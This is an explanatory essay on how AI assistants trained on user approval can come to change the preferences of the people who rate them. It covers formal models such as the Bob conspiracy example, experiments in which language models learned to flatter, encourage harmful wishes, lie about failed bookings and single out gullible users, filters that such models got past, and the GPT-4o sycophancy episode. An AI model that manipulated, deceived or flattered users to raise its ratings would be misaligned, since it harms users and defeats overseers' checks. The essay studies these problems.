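# When an AI Assistant Changes the Preferences of the User Who Evaluates It

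## What does it mean for an assistant to change the standard it is judged by?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks at a person's request. Most current assistants run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. Developers often judge how well an assistant works by asking its users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, give marks out of ten, or pick the better of two replies. Developers also use these judgements in training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of reply that people rate highly. Many services also tailor the assistant to the individual user. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this personalisation is now standard in services that hundreds of millions of people use.

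These practices assume that the user's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They point out that people's preferences change, and that an AI system that deals with a person regularly may be one of the causes. A satisfaction score therefore depends on both the service a user received and the standard by which the user judged it. When the score rises, the service may have improved. But the user may also have become easier to please, or have come to want what the assistant happens to supply, so the score can rise even if the service stays the same or gets worse. Nobody can tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

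### What a standard consists of

The user's standard is the set of beliefs, tastes, expectations and priorities by which the user judges an assistant at a given time. Carroll and colleagues write it as θ (theta), and write R_θ(a) for the score that a person with standard θ gives to service a. The same service can get very different scores under different standards. In their main example, a man called Bob would score a feed of conspiracy theories at −100 now, but at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist.

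A *belief* is something the user takes to be true. Someone who thinks an assistant's book references are genuine may give a reply full of them a 9, then look up two of the books, find that neither exists, and give the same reply a 3. A *taste* is a liking for one style over another. After a few months of bulleted replies, a user who used to want paragraphs may find them tiresome. An *expectation* is the level of service the user regards as normal. The first time an assistant turns rough notes into tidy minutes in ten seconds, the user is delighted, but by the twentieth time a thirty-second wait is irritating. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites economic models in which people count an outcome as a gain or a loss by comparing it with what they expected. A *priority* is the weight a user puts on one quality against the others. A parent who wanted recipes quickly will care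 much more about accurate ingredient lists after learning that their child has a nut allergy.

Kanwal and Tran model a person's beliefs and preferences as separate states, while Carroll and colleagues let θ cover everything that affects an evaluation, including emotions. Either a belief or a taste can change a rating, so it makes sense to count both in the standard. Passing moods are better left out. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shift while they are making a decision and then return to where they were, after a week in one experiment and within fifteen minutes in another. A user's score right after a conversation can reflect such a temporary shift, and it would be a mistake to call that a new standard.

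Priorities are the easiest part to ask about, but the answers can mislead. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who first rated how much they cared about seven qualities of an AI's replies, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then rated 29,347 replies. The average importance rating was 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factual accuracy. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour replies that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it. Concrete requests were a better guide to how people rated replies. For example, participants who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. The standard people describe therefore matches the one they apply only loosely, and θ has to mean the one they apply, since that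 is what produces the score.

In September 2025, nearly two years after the original survey, Kirk and colleagues went back to 530 participants from the same dataset. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet 92.0% agreed that their own 2023 description of how an AI should behave still held, and the 46.8% who edited it mostly made small changes. This is reassuring, because people's broad wishes seem to last. But a person can keep wanting "clear and accurate" replies for years while what she accepts as clear changes a good deal, and a general statement of her wishes would not show that change.

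### One rise in the score, two accounts of it

An invented example makes the problem exact. Dana uses an assistant to look things up for her work. In month one its replies are careful and come with sources and caveats, and she rates the service 6 out of 10. By month three the replies are brisk and confident and the sources have gone. She rates the service 8. Write a_0 for the month-one service and a_1 for the month-three service, R_0 for scores by her month-one standard and R_1 for scores by her month-three standard. Suppose we could know all four combinations:

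| | Month-one service (a_0) | Month-three service (a_1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Month-one standard (R_0)** | 6 | 5 |
| **Month-three standard (R_1)** | 7 | 8 |

The company sees only a rise from 6 to 8, which can be divided between the service and the standard in two ways.

Under Dana's earlier standard, the change in service contributes R_0(a_1) − R_0(a_0) = 5 − 6 = −1. The change in her standard, measured on the new service, contributes R_1(a_1) − R_0(a_1) = 8 − 5 = +3. The total change is +2.

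If we use her later standard instead, the change in service adds R_1(a_1) − R_1(a_0) = 8 − 7 = +1. The change in her standard, now measured on the old service, adds R_1(a_0) − R_0(a_0) = 7 − 6 = +1. The total is again +2.

Both sums are correct, but one shows the assistant getting better and the other shows it getting worse. This is because Dana came to like both services more, but the brisk one much more, which reversed their order. Had she added three points to every score, she would now give the old service a 9 and the new one an 8, and both sums would show a change of −1 in service and +3 in the standard. Averaging the results of the two sums gives 0 for service and +2 for the standard, but Dana did not rate the two services equally under either her old standard or her new one.

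Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. They compare the price of a fixed basket of goods at two dates, and must choose between the basket people bought at the start (a Laspeyres index) and the one they buy now (a Paasche index). Suppose a household buys ten coffees and two teas a week when each costs 2 euros. A year later coffee costs 3 euros and tea 1.50, and the household buys two coffees and ten teas. The price of the old basket has risen from 24 euros to 33, or 37.5%, while the price of the new one has fallen from 24 euros to 21, or 12.5%. The basket corresponds to Dana's standard and the prices to the service, so whether the service appears to have improved or worsened can likewise depend on which standard is used.

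The comparison fails in an important way, because anyone can take last year's shopping list into today's shop, but nobody can show today's assistant to the Dana of month one. She never gave the rating R_0(a_1), the 5 in the table, so an evaluator needs an earlier record or some kind of estimate instead.

### A shift, and who caused it

A *preference shift* is any change in a user's standard, whatever its cause. Many shifts have nothing to do with an assistant. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants keep track of users' changing preferences over long periods, includes a simulated user who in September likes emotional support in the form of stories. By November, after a series of made-up life events, she wants a step-by-step plan instead. In December she is anxious about a debate the next day, and the assistant has to pick the right reply out of five, one of which is in the style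 she used to like. The assistant did not cause this shift, and it serves her badly if it sticks to her old standard.

*Influence* is the part of a preference shift that would not have happened without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues define it relative to an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the assistant does nothing and the user's standard follows some path over time, ξ^θ = (θ_0, θ_1, …). Since nobody can predict a person exactly, they use a probability distribution over paths, P(ξ^θ | π_noop). An assistant that follows policy π influences the user if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop). The definition compares how the standard develops under π with how it would develop if the assistant did nothing, rather than comparing the standard at two dates. Dana's standard might therefore move three points because she changed jobs in month two, with no influence from the assistant. It might also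 stay the same because the assistant kept her from a change she would otherwise have made, which counts as influence.

Carroll and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. The July 2026 version of *Constructive Alignment* turns it into a distance between the preferences expected under the assistant's policy and those expected under a reference policy. The reference policy need not be silence, and the paper allows that culture and stage of life affect what a fair one would be. This seems right, because a person without an assistant would still ask a colleague or use a search engine, and these would shape her preferences too.

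*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI influenced its users' preferences. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Talking with the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had asked for a human. Because assignment was random, the rise cannot be explained by AI enthusiasts seeking out the AI. However, the experiment measured willingness straight after one short conversation, and Simon's results are a reason for caution about how long such a change lasts. The same team's 28-day study with OpenAI (981 participants) partly addresses this. Daily conversations moved preferences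 towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

### Flattery and learning

Flattery can raise a score without changing the user's standard. Suppose the assistant starts telling Dana that her questions are unusually perceptive, and she adds a point because she enjoys the praise. She liked praise in month one too, so her θ is the same. Only the service, a, has changed, because it now includes compliments. The extra point is therefore attributed to service, and both accounts credit the assistant with an improvement. Splitting a score into service and standard does not protect against flattery, because the user's liking for praise is accepted as part of her standard.

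The effect is visible in the ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected. Each participant talked with four models in the same sitting, without knowing which was which, and rated every conversation from 0 to 100. An AI grader scored the models' replies for sycophancy (excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery) from 1 to 10. After controlling for reply length and three other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Because people judged all four models in one sitting, a change in their standard is unlikely to explain the differences between models. This is only a correlation, since Kirk and colleagues did not vary flattery on its own, but it fits their finding that the models they tuned on people's preferences were half a point more sycophantic than the others.

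Long exposure to an assistant's praise might shift a user's preferences. If she comes to expect praise so much that she rates an honest reply lower for lacking it, her preferences have changed.

Learning also changes the standard, and people often want to learn. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a first-time parent shopping for a pushchair, who notices that some are heavy and some light but cannot say which is better. A parent who has already owned a heavy one is certain that weight matters most. Few people would say that experience had corrupted her judgement. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to use educational software or a therapy chatbot.

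Suppose a programming student's ratings match Dana's. At first she rates a ready-made program 6 and would have rated a patient explanation 5. Two months later, more comfortable with both, she rates the program 7 and the explanation 8. Most people would call this change an education. We cannot tell from the scores alone, even with a complete table, whether a change in someone's standard is good.

### Standards that do not exist yet

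Psychologists have strong evidence that in many situations people work out what they want while someone is asking them, an idea called *constructed preferences*. This suggests that users often have no definite standard at the outset for the assistant to leave alone or alter, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995), a much-cited review, describes an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets, each worth nine chips on average. One gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Players chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

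Participants chose the safe bet and the long shot about equally often, but they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had just chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Slovic favours the explanation that people focus on the sums of money when setting a price and on the odds when choosing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result with better incentives and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repeated play, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

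Something similar happens when people judge assistants. Kirk and colleagues had participants both rate and rank the same four conversations within minutes, and the highest-rated model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. Some of that is surely carelessness. Still, if a person's favourite can depend on the form of the question, her standard is less definite than the notation R_θ suggests. An assistant can also help construct that standard. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside a user, includes preferences that the user discovers only when the agent brings up the relevant facts, and asking about them directly does not elicit them.

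Researchers disagree about how far people construct their preferences. Itamar Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that construction often plays an important part, but argues that much of the evidence reflects a narrower fact, that people find absolute values hard to judge and so rely on whatever comparison is available. According to the commentary *The Synthesis of Preference*, he also holds that experimenters have picked methods likely to produce construction effects and that people have many stable "inherent" preferences. A 2008 reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, objects that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that stable preferences are compatible with construction.

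Hoeffler and Ariely take a middle position that fits assistants well. They argue that people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of product and settle them with experience. In one of their experiments, 84 students judged annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and payment, a subject on which nobody arrives with firm views. The students whose early choices involved real trade-offs developed stable preferences fastest.

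The 5 is again the doubtful entry in Dana's table, because she may not yet have had a view of brisk replies without sources in month one. She probably had one if she had spent twenty years writing reports. But if she had never used an assistant before, she may have had none, and would have made up a number if pressed for one.

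## Why would training on user approval reward changing the user?

Suppose the company behind Dana's assistant trains it on her ratings. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earns high ratings. It uses only the rating, so a point gained by changing Dana's preferences counts as much as a point gained by serving her better. If some way of answering reliably makes users easier to please, training will favour it, even though nobody at the company asked for that. Carroll and colleagues formalise this worry in a model that shows when changing the user increases the reward and when it does not.

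### A decision process in which the user can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. The rule that assigns the rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

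- S is the set of states the outside world can be in. For an assistant, a state might be the conversation so far.
- Θ is the set of standards the user might come to have.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant, such as the replies it could send.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the transition function. It gives the probability that the world will next be in state s_{t+1} and the user will next have standard θ_{t+1}, given the present state, the present standard and the assistant's action.
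- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the familiar score R_θ(a), except that it may now also depend on the state s_t in which the assistant acts and the state s_{t+1} that follows.

In the transition function, the user's standard appears on both sides of the bar, so an action can change the user as well as the world. A policy, π, is the assistant's rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which training adds up the scores.

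In the ordinary model, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. When the user's standards can change, an action has a separate score for each standard the user might have, so someone has to decide which score counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, three of which roughly describe how developers train on approval.

Real-time scoring judges each action by the standard the user has at that moment. The total to maximise is U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1. A company does something close to this if it collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply and trains the model to earn as many thumbs-up as possible over the whole conversation. Final scoring judges every action by the standard the user has at the end, so that the total is Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). Asking the user to rate a conversation once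 it is over comes close to that. Myopic scoring considers only the present step, R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), and ignores everything later. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as developers normally run it, resembles myopic scoring because it trains the model on one reply at a time. (A developer could also score by the user's initial standard, or by the standard the user would have reached without the assistant. Both have been proposed as remedies.)

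These matches are approximate. If each word of a reply counts as a step, ordinary training looks more like final scoring, since the rater judges the reply after reading all of it. Carroll and colleagues also have to assume that the conversation reveals the user's standard to the model, that people with the same standard change in the same ways, and that the training data cover enough cases. When these assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the standards of many people at many moments. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a mixture would happen to balance those standards correctly.

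In reinforcement learning terms, the user's standard could be treated as part of the state, which would keep a single reward function and remove the need for a separate symbol. The most natural way of doing this scores each step by the user's standard at that step, so it adopts real-time scoring without any discussion of that choice.

### Bob, step by step

Bob, whose scores for conspiracy content run from −100 to +100, can have one of two standards in the model. If his feed shows him conspiracy content, he has the standard θ_influenced at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he has θ_natural at the next step. These are his scores:

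| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he starts out (θ_natural)** | +10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist (θ_influenced)** | −100 | +100 |

Under real-time scoring, the first item scores −100 because Bob still has his original standard. He has changed by the second item, so that item and every later one score +100. A feed that never changes him scores 10 points per step.

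| Horizon H | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone scores 10H and exposure scores 100H − 200, so exposure scores higher when H is at least 3. Mixing the two actions never does better than the better of the two, because delaying exposure only postpones the high scores, and leaving Bob alone after he has changed scores −100. At horizons of three or more steps, real-time scoring therefore has an influence incentive, meaning that every highest-scoring policy influences the user compared with doing nothing.

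Under final scoring, exposure earns more reward than leaving Bob alone, even with a horizon of one step. The item changes Bob's preferences before he judges it, so he gives it +100, whereas leaving him alone would have earned 10. Over three steps, the totals are 300 and 30. Bob would have given the item −100 before exposure, but that score is never counted because he is only asked afterward.

Myopic scoring gives a better result here. Influencing the original Bob scores −100 and leaving him alone scores +10, so the assistant leaves him alone. But if Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist, perhaps through a friend, giving him conspiracy content scores +100 and withholding it scores −100, so the assistant keeps providing it.

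One might object that if Bob really hated the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored it at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets the original Bob make his score more extreme until he wins, and that the influenced Bob could then do the same, without end. Their reply is fair, but the objection does point to a real problem with real-time scoring, which adds up points from two different selves as though they were in the same unit. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such sums mean anything.

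In another of their examples, a user has two standards, and under both she would rather the assistant left her alone. Under the earlier one she gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Under the later one she gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, always leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time scoring therefore rewards influencing her at every step but the last, even though she dislikes it under both standards, because it makes her score more generously. Dana would have been such a user if she had added three points to every score. A company that averages star ratings over a year treats a star given under the stricter standard as equal to one given under the more generous standard, whether or not it has considered the difference.

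An incentive to influence the user is not necessarily an incentive to harm them. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. She rates a nudge from her AI personal trainer −100, but once it has got her moving, she rates being nudged +100. Here, though, many people would want the trainer to nudge her.

### Why long horizons make influence pay

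Bob's case has convenient numbers. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose a user has two possible standards, θ_old and θ_new. She starts with θ_old and moves to θ_new only if the assistant takes a particular influencing action, after which she cannot go back. There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average score per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from state s with a user whose standard is θ:

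r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) · U_RT over the first h steps.

Let s_0 be the starting state and s* the state just after the influencing action. The theorem concerns cases where some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s_0, θ_old) > ε,

where π′ ranges over all policies that never influence the user and ε is a positive number. Then, for a long enough horizon H, real-time scoring has an influence incentive. In words, if the user can be kept happier on average under the new standard than she ever could be under the old one, a system that plans far enough ahead scores best by changing her.

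The proof compares a one-off loss with a lasting gain. Reaching the influencing action takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed number of points. After that, the policy gains more than ε points a step over any policy that leaves the user as she was. The total gain grows with the horizon while the loss stays fixed, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss. In Bob's case the loss is 200 points and the gain is 90 a step, so exposure comes out ahead at the third step (200/90 is about 2.2). Bob falls outside the theorem, strictly speaking, because he reverts when the feed leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is the same. Even a very small gain is enough over a long horizon. Suppose a change in an assistant's manner lowers its rating by one point a day for a month, while the user resists it, and then raises each daily rating by a twentieth of a point. The gain makes up for the loss 600 days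 after that month.

The theorem describes the best possible policy, which a training run may never find. It may also require a much longer horizon than developers use. It assumes that users who dislike the early steps stay, but real users can leave. It also doesn't imply that influence is the only way to score well, since an assistant can raise its total by answering better.

### Why short horizons are no cure

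Training with a long horizon rewards influencing the user, so a natural remedy is to shorten the horizon, and this would work for Bob. It would also prevent some kinds of influence, because an assistant that needs ten conversations to change someone's mind cannot learn to do it if training only optimizes for reward within one. But training with a short horizon also ignores harms that come later, as Carroll and colleagues show with clickbait.

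In a made-up example, a trusting reader gives an ordinary headline 5 points and a clickbait headline 8. One clickbait headline disillusions her, and from then on she gives ordinary headlines only 2. A system that looks one step ahead sends the clickbait, since 8 beats 5. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 2 + 2 = 12, while three ordinary headlines earn 15. The best plan is to send two ordinary headlines and then clickbait, for 18 points, because after the last step there are no later ratings to lower. Clickbait lowers the reader's trust, which is part of the standard she rates by, so a one-step horizon produces an influence incentive that a longer horizon mostly removes.

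YouTube explored longer horizons in its recommender system partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon may introduce other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops sending clickbait when its horizon grows, but habit-forming sequences of videos now increase its reward. They give no general rule for choosing the right horizon length.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. A recommender may look myopic because it chooses one video at a time, always the one with the highest predicted watching time for the whole session. But its developers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the sessions that its own choices produced, then deploy it again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop is a standard method of long-horizon reinforcement learning, carried out in stages. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender's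 choices approach those of a system that plans over the whole session. The same should apply to an assistant trained on single replies, if the training signal for each reply includes whether the user came back the next month.

### No intention is needed

Training can reward an assistant for changing Bob even if the assistant never plans to. It strengthens whatever produced high scores, and the way users change is one of the things that affect the scores. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive likewise requires no plan. They imagine an objective that rewards only randomness and has no term for the user. The best policy behaves at random, which may happen to move users' standards in ways that inaction would not. By their definition this objective has an influence incentive, even though changing users does not raise the score. Others would call that a side effect and use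 "incentive" only where control over the user's standard would raise the score. The broader definition suits a developer who wants to know what will happen to users, but meeting it does not show that a model is manipulative in the everyday sense.

A system can also influence people without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues work through a cooking game in which a person and a robot make onion soup together. The person enjoys whichever job she has been doing lately. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions gets more enjoyment from each soup. If she starts out liking only plates, a robot that maximises real-time scores does best to stand in front of the plates until she gives up and carries onions, which she eventually likes. The robot changes her preference without telling her anything. An assistant that makes one way of working much easier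 than the others could change its users in the same way.

In 2019 Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. A year later Krueger, Maharaj and Leike wrote about "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a learning system changes the inputs it later receives. They recommended keeping systems myopic, but warned that some training setups reveal the value of influence even so. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna treated the problem as a kind of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the source of its feedback instead of earning good feedback. By 2023 researchers had shown the effect in experiments with recommender systems. Most of this work tried to remove influence incentives altogether. Carroll and colleagues also asked what a developer should aim for instead,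 given that people's preferences will change anyway.

### What happened when researchers trained on simulated approval

All of this concerns ideal policies in small invented worlds. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training would find such behaviour in language models. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Simulated users, themselves played by language models, talked with it and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those verdicts, let the new version talk to users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations between them:

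| Setting | What earned approval | What the model came to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encouraged the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Hearing nothing about an error in the booking tool, which the user could not see | Claimed the booking had gone through, or talked the user out of making it |
| Advice about a risky act | A good first experience after going ahead, which raised later ratings | Left out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
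| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The model almost always behaved well at first, except in some conversations about risky acts. Within a few rounds of training it had learned the behaviour in the right-hand column, and further rounds made it more extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Only the booking and advice settings involve a change in the user's standard. The therapy and politics models gave people what they already approved of, which is a worse form of flattery. The booking model made users believe something false or doubt whether a trip to New York was worth making in that weather, and the advice model changed what users chose and then received the ratings that followed. Both raised their scores by changing the person who gave them. Training produced these behaviors as readily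 as flattery, which fits the claim that the calculation does not distinguish between them.

In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic, especially in therapy, where many people would thank a chatbot for telling them a hard truth. Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who would reward encouragement of a harmful wish, and a majority who would not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the groups apart by details in each user's background. Most of the gameable users' background texts contained hints that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints. The effect also showed little sign of weakening as the gameable group became smaller.

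This kind of behaviour is hard to detect from averages. If 98 users in 100 get good advice, a satisfaction survey or a sample of conversations will probably look fine. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the difference disappeared entirely when only 2% of the therapy users were gameable.

### How far the safeguards helped

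The researchers tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. Benchmark scores rose, however, so the remedy mainly made the models look better.

The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one that used a written set of principles and one that kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about whether bookings were completed, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is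 harder for a user or an auditor to notice.

The researchers were surprised at how little filtering achieved and looked for the reason. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter had caught much of the bad behaviour, so the model trained only on borderline conversations that the judge considered harmless. It still learned to behave harmfully in general. Presumably the borderline conversations that users liked best leaned towards harm, and training pushed the model in that direction. In the booking and advice settings, the judge failed to recognise much of the harmful behaviour.

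Monitoring the model's reasoning for stated bad intentions would not have helped much either, because it would have missed most of the harmful advice. Williams and colleagues gave one trained therapy model a private space to reason before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often accepted deceiving users for their benefit. It rarely contained an openly harmful motive. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its reply.

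### What simulated users cannot show

The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers' instructions made them do so. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but not how many real people would reward an assistant for encouraging a drug habit, or how consistently. Williams and colleagues accept this, but argue that the exact share matters less because the 2% result shows that a few such users are enough. Their argument is persuasive for the therapy setting, the only one in which they varied the share. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic because a person who tries something harmful there always has a pleasant first experience. Their only response is that a model could pick out the people for whom that is true.

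The simulated users also could not change over time as people do, because each existed for only one conversation of one or two exchanges. The experiment could produce a false belief or a hasty decision within a conversation, but not a slow change in what someone regards as a good answer. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase noticeably compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to a weak training method. The experiment therefore leaves untested the prediction that longer horizons increase the incentive to influence users.

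Evidence from real raters is more readily available for deception than for preference change. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and others in which training on human judgements led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and programming questions. Those people were outside raters, and the models had no information about them as individuals. A model trained on its own users' feedback has more information, because the conversation reveals things about the person giving the feedback. Other things being equal, this makes users' feedback easier to exploit than outside raters' feedback.

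### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and after a few days of complaints the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

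OpenAI's automated evaluations before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. None of the evaluations tested specifically for sycophancy.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The episode still supports the part of the argument about approval, since a signal that looked like satisfaction pushed a widely used assistant towards telling people what they wanted to hear. It is much weaker evidence that users' standards changed. The users who approved in testing may always have enjoyed praise that much, and the update was live for only a few days, too short to tell whether it had changed what anyone expected from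 an assistant.

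## Do assistants change users' opinions and tastes?

To find out whether an assistant changes its users, researchers need to randomly assign people to different assistants and compare what the groups think. Most such experiments measure political opinions, which are easy to ask about on a five-point scale. These opinions are part of the standard by which users judge an assistant's answers, so someone who has come to oppose the death penalty will judge a summary of the arguments about it differently.

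### Writing alongside a biased assistant

In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published two such experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, in *Science Advances*. Participants typed a short essay on a disputed question in a simple word processor with autocomplete. As they typed, the software suggested the next 24 words or so, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The researchers had set up the language model behind it to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the software completed the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

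In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help, another used an autocomplete feature that ran on GPT-3.5 and favoured testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. Everybody then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones. On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than people who had written alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so at least part of the shift came from writing with the assistant and not from the information it supplied.

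About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested text, and their opinions shifted too. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between whole groups, because these people chose to ignore the suggestions. But people who reject arguments for testing probably oppose it, which would make a shift towards it harder to find.

The first experiment did not record participants' opinions before they wrote. For the second, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the task, which provided a *pre-interaction baseline*, a record from before a person uses the assistant. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Their opinions moved from the baseline towards the assistant's side, while the control group's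 did not move. The control group's change estimates the *natural shift*, the change that would have happened without the assistant. This was roughly zero, so the movement in the other groups counts as influence.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tried to reduce the shift by warning some participants before the task that the suggestions were biased and telling others right after it. Neither step worked, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Most participants firmly rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them, and according to Science News roughly three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A developer who asked these users whether the assistant had swayed them would therefore have got the wrong answer from most.

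Nobody has established why writing with the assistant changes people's minds. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or remember the assistant's arguments more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) similarly proposes that people who write with AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and extend the text in front of them. This would fit the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, since they still had to read a suggestion to reject it.

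How long the change lasts should depend on which of these explanations is right. If opinions shift only because the arguments are fresh in memory, the shift should fade quickly. But someone who concludes that she must be against fracking because she just wrote an essay against it may keep that opinion. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

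*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the same basic result from an earlier experiment, in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The assistant's slant appeared both in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and in the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. However, Naaman worked on both projects, and in both the researchers deliberately made the assistant favor one side.

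### Summaries that nobody slanted on purpose

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary case, in which someone uses a chatbot to look up a historical event. The 1,912 participants resembled the US population on several characteristics. Each read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and about student protests in 1968 that demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

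Shu and colleagues randomly gave each participant either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by GPT-4o. They told the model only to act as a historian and teacher for the default version, and prompted it to frame the events in a liberal or a conservative way for the other two. All the summaries were factually accurate. After reading each one, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

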